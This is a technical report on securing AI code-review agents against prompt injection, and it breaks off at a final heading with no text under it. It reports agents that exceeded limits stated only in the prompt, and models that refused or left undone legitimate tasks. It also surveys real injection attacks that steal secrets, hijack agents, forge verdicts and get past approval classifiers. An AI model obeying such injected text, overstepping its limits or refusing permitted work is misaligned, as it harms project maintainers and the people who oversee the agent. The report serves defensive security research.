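Two runs with different secrets form a leak if the attacker does the same thing in both but sees different results, because the results then reveal something about the secret. An agent is relatively secure only if, for every such pair, there are two reference runs with the same two secrets that also form a leak. The attacker's input must be the same in both reference runs, but it may differ from the input in the agent's runs.

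In Dongol's main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email comes from an attacker and leads the model to fetch a web address that contains the account number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The real agent fails the test because its fetch reveals the number.

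The monitor can prevent this with a fence, a rule that takes tools away once the agent reads untrusted text. When the agent opens the email, the monitor revokes the fetching tool. The model may still request the address, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker receives nothing. Alice still gets her summary because the plan didn't need that tool.

An agent can break its user's rule and still pass the test. For example, Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an attacker's email makes it send the calendar without such a request. The attacker could have obtained the same information by asking for a meeting, so the agent is still relatively secure against this injection. If another injection makes the agent add a password-reset code to the reply, the agent fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

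The fence theorem generalises the first example. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection can call, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever instructions it takes from the text. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent. The monitor refuses each injected call without changing anything the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait during that call and then continue in step with the real one.

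The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the timing of the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. A model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret is outside the theorem.
- All tool calls and all untrusted text pass through the monitor, and trusted software runs the plan.
- A refused call leaves no sign that the attacker can see, such as a public error message.
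- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages, but not their timing.
- Outsiders cannot write to any source that the plan treats as trusted.

Limits on the agent's tools have to be in place before it reads any untrusted text. Dongol gives examples in which the agent drops its sending tool only after reading the email, so an injected call can get through before the tool is gone. In code review, even the title and description come from a stranger, so the reviewing agent should start without the dangerous tools. Marking text as untrusted gives no comparable guarantee, because the worst possible model can still obey it.

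The basic test for relative security can also accept an agent that leaks more than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent tells outsiders whether their guess at a secret number is right, while the real agent, once misled, reveals the whole number. The test accepts the real agent because, for any two possible numbers, some guess to the reference agent would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects the real agent, and agents that meet the conditions of the fence theorem satisfy this version too.

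### What relative security leaves open in code review

The theorem concerns leaks, and a false approval need not leak anything. Dongol explicitly excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent act wrongly without revealing a secret. The reviewer in the running example has nothing private to reveal, so it would pass the test even if an attacker dictated every verdict. The proof would be correct, but it would not address the project's main risk.

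The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. This excludes reviewers that decide which files to open as they go. A project could instead write a fixed plan, such as the three steps above, and start by supplying all the files it considers relevant. But the reviewer could then no longer open more files in response to what it found. To check the claim that every caller takes `name` from a fixed list, for example, it might need a file that nobody thought to include.

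The reporting tool is a harder problem because the theorem requires the monitor to revoke every tool that an injection can call, and a reviewer has to report after it reads. The monitor can't revoke the tool for posting reviews without blocking the review, but while the tool stays available, an injection can call it and the theorem doesn't apply. Passing the review to a separate job does not change this, because the job only delivers what the agent has requested.

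A monitor that denied every call would make any agent relatively secure, since the reference agent would lose the same calls. Dongol therefore calls for a separate check of whether the agent can still do its task. For an AI reviewer, the practical choice is to revoke every permission except reporting and restrict the form of the report, which limits leaks but not false approvals.

The theorem also matters for projects that review many pull requests one after another. If the monitor restores a tool for the next request while the previous contributor's text is still in the context window, that text can cause the model to misuse the tool. A reviewer should therefore start a new session for each pull request, clearing the context and anything else the model has kept from the previous one.

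### Enforced limits compared with prompted ones

Ahn and Kim's finding that code enforces output rules more reliably than a prompt has parallels for limits on actions. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), AI agents translated parts of a particle physics program from Fortran to C++, with one agent writing the code and another checking it. In eight runs, a program called CodeScribe enforced the limits on the agents. In three others, Claude Code ran the same kind of write-and-check loop with the limits stated in the prompt.

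When the limit on model calls was stated only in the prompt, the writing agent often exceeded it, and in one phase it made 67 calls against a limit of 30. Under CodeScribe, the software counted the calls and stopped the agent, so no phase exceeded the limit. The agents ignored the prompted limit for no apparent reason, even though nobody was attacking them, so a rule in a prompt would be a poor safeguard against text written to defeat it.

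The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of enforcement, because the two set-ups also used different base agents. For example, the prompted agents had an unrestricted shell, while CodeScribe allowed only certain commands. Enforcement also had a drawback. Claude Sonnet 5 used much of its budget retrying failed commands and finished three files in each of its two CodeScribe runs, compared with 12 to 15 for Claude Opus 5.

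A list of permitted commands is a weak limit unless the sandbox also controls which files and network addresses those commands can reach. In one transcript, CodeScribe blocked an attempt to process a table with the tool awk, and the agent did the same work in Python, which was on the list. This was harmless, but a general programming language can do most of what the blocked tools can.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that enforces more complicated rules, called contracts. A contract can refer to earlier actions as well as the current one. For example, it may allow a refund only after someone has approved it, and only up to a set amount. Software checks every proposed tool call against the contracts and blocks violations without using a model.

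They compared this with other ways of applying the same written procedures to a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in seven kinds of customer service. The table gives averages across the seven.

| How the procedure applied | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
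| Contracts enforced by software | 90% | 98% |

The prompt prevented most forbidden tasks, but it also made the agent refuse many permitted ones. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45%, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent against prompt injection, using recorded runs from the benchmark AgentDojo. The contracts blocked an action if its target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from untrusted tool output and did not belong to the user's task. For GPT-4o, the contracts reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. With them, the agent completed 71.8% of the tasks that contained no injection, compared with 72.6% without them, a difference of one task.

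The figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model might obey fewer or different injections, which would change both success rates. The legitimate targets in each task's contract came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real project would not have. Because the runs were recordings, the test could not show what an agent would have tried after the software blocked a call.

Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious tool call. They distracted the agent from its task or changed what it wrote in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves, so the contracts did not block it. A false review could get through either as misleading text in a comment or as a call to the review tool with the permitted value "approve".

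## What damage remains when the model is misled

A project can work out the worst that a misled reviewer could do without knowing how often injections succeed. It assumes that the attacker controls the model completely and then asks what the permitted outputs and actions still allow. In symbols, the bounded damage is

D = max (a in A) L(a)

D is the largest loss that can result from any series of outputs and actions the surrounding software permits, once every person and program that receives those outputs has responded to them. If an injection succeeds with probability q and does no harm otherwise, the expected loss from one attempt is at most qD. A more resistant model lowers q, while limits on outputs and actions lower D.

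Few projects could put a number on L(a), but they can still compare set-ups by listing the possible outcomes. The list starts with everything the agent can read, including files, passwords on the machine and notes from earlier sessions. It then covers every output and action, how often the agent may use each, and who or what acts on the result. It also includes dangerous combinations of these, such as the lethal trifecta.

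The attacker's assumed control ends at the limits that software enforces, so the result holds only while those limits work.

### One reviewer, three set-ups

The reviewer in the running example reads a public repository, has no secrets and returns a verdict, a severity and a comment of up to 500 characters. Under an attacker's control, it could approve a vulnerable version of `find_account`, give it the lowest severity and give false reasons why it is safe. It could also post an insult or a link to a harmful website under the project's name. It could not change the code, steal a password or merge anything by itself. In the worst case, the human maintainer relies on the approval, misses the flaw and merges the change.

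The attacker wrote the code as well as the misleading text, so the project should assume the code contains a flaw chosen to be hard for a person to spot.

Now suppose the project gives the reviewing agent a token that can write to the repository and an open network connection to install packages and run tests. The attacker no longer needs a verdict, because the agent can change whatever the token allows. A rule that the main branch accepts only reviewed changes still helps, as long as the token can't bypass it. The agent can also send anything it can read to any address, so the 500-character limit no longer restricts leaks. If the repository is private, its code is at risk. A stolen password for another service may keep working after the review ends, until someone revokes it.

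In the other variant, the reviewer has no token or network access and produces the same outputs as in the running example, but the project automatically merges every change it approves. One false "approve" puts the attacker's code into the project without anyone reading it. The code may then run on the project's servers or on the computers of everyone who installs the next release. A reviewer with hardly any permissions can therefore do as much damage as one with a token and network access.

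### Limits drawn too wide and damage through the job itself

The two variants need different remedies. A reviewer can do its job without writing to the repository, so damage through a write token results from giving the reviewer more access than it needs. The project can remove the token and still get the same reviews. Blocking network access may prevent some tests from running, but the project can run those in a separate job without a model.

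In the second variant, by contrast, the reviewer's job is to approve changes. The project can change what happens after an approval, but as long as the reviewer can approve good changes, an attacker may get it to approve a bad one.

The damage that remains depends on the agent's task. A coding agent has to write code, so it can do damage through its intended function by writing a backdoor. Nakibly and Babo found an example in a small game project whose owner lets a coding agent carry out users' requests. One request contained hidden instructions to add something that would secretly benefit the user who made the request. The agent needed no unusual permission to comply, because its job is to add what users ask for.

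A harmless-looking output can also be dangerous if the agent can read sensitive data. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) lists a case in which GitHub's Agentic Workflows read private repositories and posted the contents in a public comment. Such an agent often has to comment, so limiting what it can read is more promising than limiting its comments.

### What attackers have tried on GitHub

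Nakibly and Babo's census shows which kinds of damage attackers have sought. It covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. These include all the public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. The rest come from an archive that reaches back to August 2025. The researchers confirmed 43 attacks on other people's agents. The table sorts these attacks by goal and by the kind of agent they addressed. Triage agents sort and label new issues.

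| Goal | Attacks | Triage agent | CI agent | Code reviewer | Any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 (44%) | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hijack the agent for another job | 16 (37%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 (19%) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attempts to steal secrets were mostly aimed at passwords and tokens in the agent's environment. They can succeed only if the agent has access to secrets and a way to send them out, so limits that remove either one can stop the theft whatever the model does.

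Much of the hijacking share comes from one account, which filed 11 of the 16 hijackings on a single day in June. It planted them in its own repositories to make any agent working there promote its projects. Of the 32 attacks from other accounts, 59% sought secrets, 25% tried to forge a verdict and 16% were hijackings.

The forgeries come closest to a false approval. One, an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, contained a false claim that it had passed an earlier check and instructions for the triage agent to return the values that would let it through. An output-shape check would have accepted those values because they were the ones the project's own gate expected. Three other forgeries, in a repository for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, were attempts to change the labels on someone else's pull request. A rule confining the agent to the item that started its run would have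 blocked them.

Seven of the eight forgeries named the target agent's tools or output fields, while only two of the other 35 attacks did. Nakibly and Babo conclude that the attackers had read the project's workflow files first. In a public project, an attacker can read the schema that limits the reviewer's answers and see which answers are available. Keeping the schema secret would help little in code review, because "approve" is easy to guess.

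None of the 43 attacks in the census was an attempt to forge a code review verdict. Only two addressed a code reviewer, and both were attempts to obtain secrets. The census shows that attackers try to forge the decisions of AI agents, but applying this finding to code review is an extrapolation.

The method detects only hidden text, though, so it would have missed the most obvious way of misleading a reviewer. In issues, pull requests and comments, it looked only for HTML comments. It did not cover visible text, commit messages, instruction files or the submitted code, so it would not have counted a false claim in a code comment above `find_account`.

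Coverage was also uneven. The complete collection from June to September contains no comments or reviews, and for August 2026 the archive has only about 2% as many issues as the collection. The archive also has no pull request descriptions after 9 October 2025. The manual review corrected the classifiers' false alarms but could not recover attacks they had missed. For these reasons, Nakibly and Babo treat their counts as lower bounds.

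Some of the 43 may have been tests by security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo kept these six in the count because the services can receive real secrets, and the victim can't tell whether a researcher or a thief is behind the attack.

The census counts attempts, and in an offline replay four of the five models tested followed none of them. But on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. Any agent that searches old issues for background can still read that text. If it follows that text, the harm it could do depends on its own permissions, which may be wider than those of the agent the attacker targeted.

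### Boundaries that failed in 2026

Security researchers have shown that several widely used agents had access to more than their jobs required. In April 2026, Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. According to the news site SecurityWeek, text in pull request titles, issues or comments could take over these agents when they ran on GitHub Actions. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, inspects code changes for vulnerabilities. It revealed credentials as a security finding or in the job's log, both normal places for a reviewer's output.

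The boundary between the agent and the credentials failed. A project can't rely on a key staying secret if the AI reviewer can both read the key and write text. All three companies paid Guan a reward, but none published a security advisory, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. Projects that had copied an unsafe configuration may therefore not have heard that they needed to change it.

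*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Claude Code's GitHub workflow that could have let an attacker compromise any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Before the article was published, attackers were already exploiting variants of the configuration mistakes it describes.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes a common fault in which one part of the product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark while using more authority than the first part's check accounted for. In a workflow at OpenAI, for example, instructions from one agent's run could persist and influence a second agent. Checking each agent separately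 would miss this, because the damage depends on what the second agent is allowed to do with the first one's output.

The companies repaired these flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic issued several patches and registered the vulnerability publicly. Google's flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. However, Novee Security found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Patching the agent does not necessarily fix a workflow file that gives the agent too much authority, so Novee also advised projects to limit what their tokens can do.

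In July, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated the danger of using a model's judgement as the approval step. Their *Exploit Brief* describes how they asked Claude Code and Codex to check the security of an outside library. Both products were in modes where an AI classifier, rather than a person, decides whether most commands may run. Text in the library led the agents to run a harmful program that came with it. The attack worked with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, a model noticed something inconsistent about the program but ran it anyway.

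The decision in this approval step depended on a model's reading of the situation, even though the step looked like a control outside the agent. To limit the damage, a project should assume that the classifier will approve any command, and rely on the sandbox to restrict what the command can reach. Khlaaf and Milanov warn that sandboxes fail too, citing two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox. They report that their demonstration, which did not include a sandbox escape, succeeded repeatedly, but they don't give a success rate.

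The attack fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, but AI Now told them about it and offered to help them reproduce it. AI Now recommends that organisations with safety-critical operations keep AI agents away from untrusted data in several circumstances, including when the agent can run arbitrary code and when its output informs a security decision. Taken literally, this advice would stop these organisations from using even the restricted reviewer in the running example, because its verdict helps decide whether code is safe to merge.

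Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagreed with such a broad conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He accepts that training can't remove the weakness, but he thinks the danger comes from one flawed set-up, in which a single process has untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to guard it. The running example supports him on stolen secrets and harmful commands, because its reviewer has no secrets and can't run anything. The example doesn't resolve AI Now's objection to using the model's output in a security decision.

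Another demonstration from July, Ghostcommit, got a secret past scanners by putting it in a form they did not recognise. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how the ASSET Research Group placed instructions for AI agents in an image, which a coding agent followed during a later task. The harm occurred after the review, through an agent with more access than the reviewer needed. A list of possible damage should therefore cover the harm possible through every agent that will read a file after it is merged.

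*Ghostcommit Attack Leveraged Images to Steal Secrets*, from the security company NSFOCUS, reports that whether secrets leaked depended mostly on the coding tool. Cursor and Antigravity leaked them with several models, while Claude Code refused even with the same underlying model. NSFOCUS concludes that a tool's security boundaries matter more than the model's training. The comparison shows that the surrounding program matters, but the model still made the refusal, perhaps because the tool gave it different instructions. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence for enforced limits than a request blocked by software would be. Keeping the secret away from the agent would have protected it in every tool, whatever form the output took.

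### What happens after a wrong verdict

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how the people and programs that receive it use it. If an administrator turns on the option that GitHub introduced in September, Copilot's approval counts towards a merge. A mistaken approval can then satisfy a rule that only people could satisfy before, even if the model is no easier to mislead.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI approval replaces a human one. Suppose that each human reviewer misses a certain flaw with probability m, independently of the others. If the project requires two human approvals, the flaw gets through with probability

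m × m = m²

Suppose a project requires two human reviewers to approve each change, and each independently misses a given flaw 30% of the time, an invented figure. The probability that both miss it is 9%. If an AI approval replaces one of the reviewers and an attacker controls the AI, the probability that the flaw gets through rises to 30%. If the project keeps both reviewers and adds the AI as a third, the probability stays at 9%, provided that the people are as careful as before. If the AI's approval makes them less careful, so that each misses the flaw 40% of the time, the probability rises to 16%, and the project is worse protected against this attack than it was without the AI. It may still benefit overall if the AI catches enough ordinary mistakes.

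People tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), and AI Now cites research on this when it questions how much human oversight would help. The human approval may also have been weak to begin with. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) mentions a survey in which 73% of merged pull requests in active repositories received no substantive review from a person or a bot. That figure depends heavily on what counted as substantive, and many of the changes may have been trivial. Still, a project shouldn't assume that its second approval involved a second careful reading.

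If a project requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, nobody has to examine the code before it is merged. The merge still requires either someone with write access or an automatic rule. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, so an attacker can't get a harmless version approved and then replace it, but this doesn't help if the first version already contains the flaw.

Limiting Copilot's approvals to certain file paths reduces the damage if the project chooses those paths by what the files can do. An error in an ordinary help page may only confuse a reader. A change to a workflow file can affect jobs that have passwords, and a change to a dependency list can bring in someone else's program. An instruction file for AI agents may look like documentation, but it can influence every later session that reads it. The project should therefore not let Copilot approve changes to workflow files,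 dependency lists or agent instruction files, even if most of those changes are small.

The author of a change may also be an AI agent. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. An issue filed by a stranger could mislead the coding agent. The agent's code would then reach the reviewer under the name of a bot the project trusts, perhaps with the same misleading explanation attached. GitHub announced this change separately from the one that lets Copilot's approvals count toward required reviews, so it isn't clear whether Copilot can supply a required approval for its own agent's work. A project that allowed this would need another check, either by a person or by software that examines the code.

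Some damage can happen before the review is finished. By default, GitHub treats its coding agent like an outside contributor and waits for a person's approval before running workflows on the agent's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step so that tests start sooner. GitHub warns that the workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. If they do, harmful code from a misled agent could use those tokens and secrets during testing, and a reviewer who later requests changes would be too late to prevent it.

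Attackers may also be able to forge a verdict without misleading the reviewer. Some projects record their agents' decisions in hidden comments that other programs or agents read. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such markers, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on a public thread can type the same text. Whether a forged marker works depends on whether the program or agent reading it checks who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not test this, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker.

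Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts. For permissions, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. They also advise never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate. Checking who posted a marker blocks forgeries by strangers. But if a stranger misleads the AI reviewer into approving a change, the reviewer posts that approval from the project's own account, so it passes the check.

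## How well current models resist injected instructions

Limits on outputs and actions determine how much harm a misled reviewer can do, but how often an attacker can mislead it depends on the model. Model-level resistance is a model's measured tendency not to follow injected text. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a given test. Model-level prevention would mean that untrusted text never changes the model's behaviour in ways the task doesn't warrant. Nobody has shown this for any general-purpose model. Attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against some models in certain tests, but these rates are weak evidence about attacks the tests left out.

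### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the sources of text in a model's context. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. A pull request usually reaches the reviewing model through a tool, so an instruction hidden in it should have the lowest rank, but only the training enforces this ranking.

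StruQ uses ordinary software to mark off the data with delimiters that the data's author cannot fake, and trains the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign adds training on pairs of answers, one that follows the real instruction and one that obeys the injection, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Both methods teach a model to disregard orders in the data, which may explain why they worked less well in Liu, Tang and Tung's experiments when the injected text supplied false criteria.

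According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models automatically. The training used self-play, in which a model improves by competing against an opponent that can also improve. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic employs human experts to attack its models and takes part in outside competitions.

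### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

Each scenario began partway through an ordinary job. The participant could read the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to make the agent take, and controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a file. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use several tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed the attack from the user. Concealment matters in code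 review too, because a maintainer is more likely to read the reviewer's comment than its full log.

Attackers succeeded against every model. Their success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and was 4.8% against Kimi K2. Anthropic's models did best, with rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini failed at least once in all 37. A model that resists most attempts can therefore still fail in many tasks if an attacker keeps trying.

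Fifteen of the competition's 41 scenarios involved coding agents. These scenarios used copies of real open-source repositories, review workflows modelled on GitHub's, and conversations based on records from real coding tools. The injected text appeared in places an outsider could plausibly control, including comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools and 3.1% for agents that operated a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. The 2.5% figure covers several kinds of coding work, so it isn't the success rate for attacks on AI code reviewers specifically.

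The competition also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which is named after the method used to train it to resist injection. The researchers later selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Of these, 217 were against SecAlign-70B, so attackers must have beaten it in at least 25 scenarios. The model evidently remained vulnerable to many attacks despite its training.

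Successful attacks often also worked on other models. When the researchers reran 2,679 of them, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks taken from weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so an attacker may be able to reuse a successful text against many projects.

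Real attackers usually know less about the agent's conversation than these participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. However, the rates also include failed drafts and attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker might succeed more often. Most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, and the competition excluded the filters that some providers normally run alongside their models.

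### Benchmarks with prepared attacks

The benchmark INFUSE tests agents on longer tasks. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 jobs to do through a command line and placed prepared attacks in the material the agents encountered. Without defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when software checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file. Compared with human reviewers on a sample of runs, the language model tended to miss successful attacks, so the 19.6% figure may be too low.

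Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano were next, both at 8.4%. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, although it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and also did the requested work, so completing the user's task does not show that a model ignored an injection.

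The program around the model also seems to matter. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in INFUSE's simple agent and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of the others would probably also have failed if repeated in the original agent, because models don't respond identically each time. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks sometimes failed when they repeated them on the same model.

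Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, tested single calls to a model instead of whole jobs. They built ten example applications, each with three levels of defence, and collected 194,331 distinct attacks from people who played a game based on them. They kept 210 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 34 models. Each answer received a score s between 0 and 1 for how close it came to the attacker's aim. A model's vulnerability score is the average

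V = (1/|T|) Σ (t in T) (1/|Aₜ|) Σ (a in Aₜ) (1/N) Σ (k = 1 to N) sₖ(a, t)

Here T is the set of applications at their different defence levels, Aₜ is the set of attacks on application t, and N is the number of repetitions (five). Lower scores are better. Unlike an attack success rate, V also counts partial successes.

In one of the paper's worked examples, a coding assistant at a code review step reads a file of project rules that an attacker has altered. The attack succeeds if the assistant adds a particular malicious package to the code or plans to add it. This tests a real danger of instruction files, but not whether the assistant would approve someone else's bad code. The researchers also found that the best and worst models varied with the type of task, so a model with a good overall score may not be the best reviewer.

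The choice of attacks greatly affected the results. The 210 selected attacks averaged a score of 0.56 across the models used to choose them, while the weaker attacks the researchers released publicly averaged 0.18. A developer who tested a model only with the public set could get a much more favourable impression of it.

The studies disagree about whether more capable models are more resistant. Bazinska and colleagues found a clear correlation, but the two most capable models they tested ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, and in INFUSE newer models were not consistently safer. Reasoning before answering seems to help more reliably. It made most models in Bazinska and colleagues' tests more secure, except for very small ones. In the rerun of the competition's attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of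 the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

### Figures from the developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, come from a benchmark by Gray Swan. The table uses the figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

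| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. An outside company made the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the evaluations for its system card itself, including the comparison with its competitors. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

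According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 system card put the success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol, the most capable version, at about 0.05%. The average success rate for indirect attacks was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Code reviewers mainly face indirect attacks, so the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to their risk. OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies used different tests.

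OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its alignment tests examine whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same applies to injection tests in which no attack succeeded.

### Replaying real attacks from GitHub

Nakibly and Babo tested five recent models against the 43 attacks from their census. Each model received the item's title and raw text, along with a short system prompt that gave it the targeted agent's job. It could request four tools, including a shell, but the researchers recorded the requests without carrying them out. They also ran every item without its HTML comments. An action counted as compliance only if the model took it when the hidden text was present and not when it was removed.

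| Model | Followed the injection | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer after comments were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight of the attacks (19%), seven fully and one partly. These included four of the eight attempts to forge an agent's verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort new issues. Small, fast models are a natural choice for that work because the agent has to run on every issue. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model followed any of the attacks.

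In OpenAI's own tests, Luna had done slightly better than Terra against indirect attacks, but Terra followed none of the attacks in the replay. Both results can be true because the attacks and tasks differed, so a single published rate is a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular job.

Opus 5.5 followed none of the attacks either, but it gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, which left those legitimate tasks undone. If an AI reviewer behaved this way, a contributor could prevent a review by including suspicious text, and a human reviewer would need to take over. Haiku and Sonnet often completed the task and warned about the injection, which is more useful to a maintainer.

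The replay provides little evidence about forged code review verdicts, because none of the 43 attacks attempted one. Nakibly and Babo also ran each version only once per model, judged multi-step attacks by the model's first response, and did not adapt the original texts to the models they tested.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence, sees which attempts fail and changes the attack accordingly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks to break twelve defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A defence may stop every attack in a fixed collection because its developers had already accounted for those attacks or because its training data included them.

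This result weakens claims based on old attack collections, but it doesn't show that all models are equally easy to mislead. Participants in the public competition could adapt their attacks too, and Opus 4.5 still resisted 99.5% of attempts. Developers have also begun using adaptive attackers in their own tests. In Anthropic's tests, an adversary that combined several known techniques had a success rate of 1%, according to PYMNTS, which describes this as a "meaningful risk". An attacker with a new technique might succeed more often.

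Stronger attacks can also succeed much more often against the same model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. On the first attempt, these succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, about nine times the rate in the competition. With 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of success rose to 63%.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

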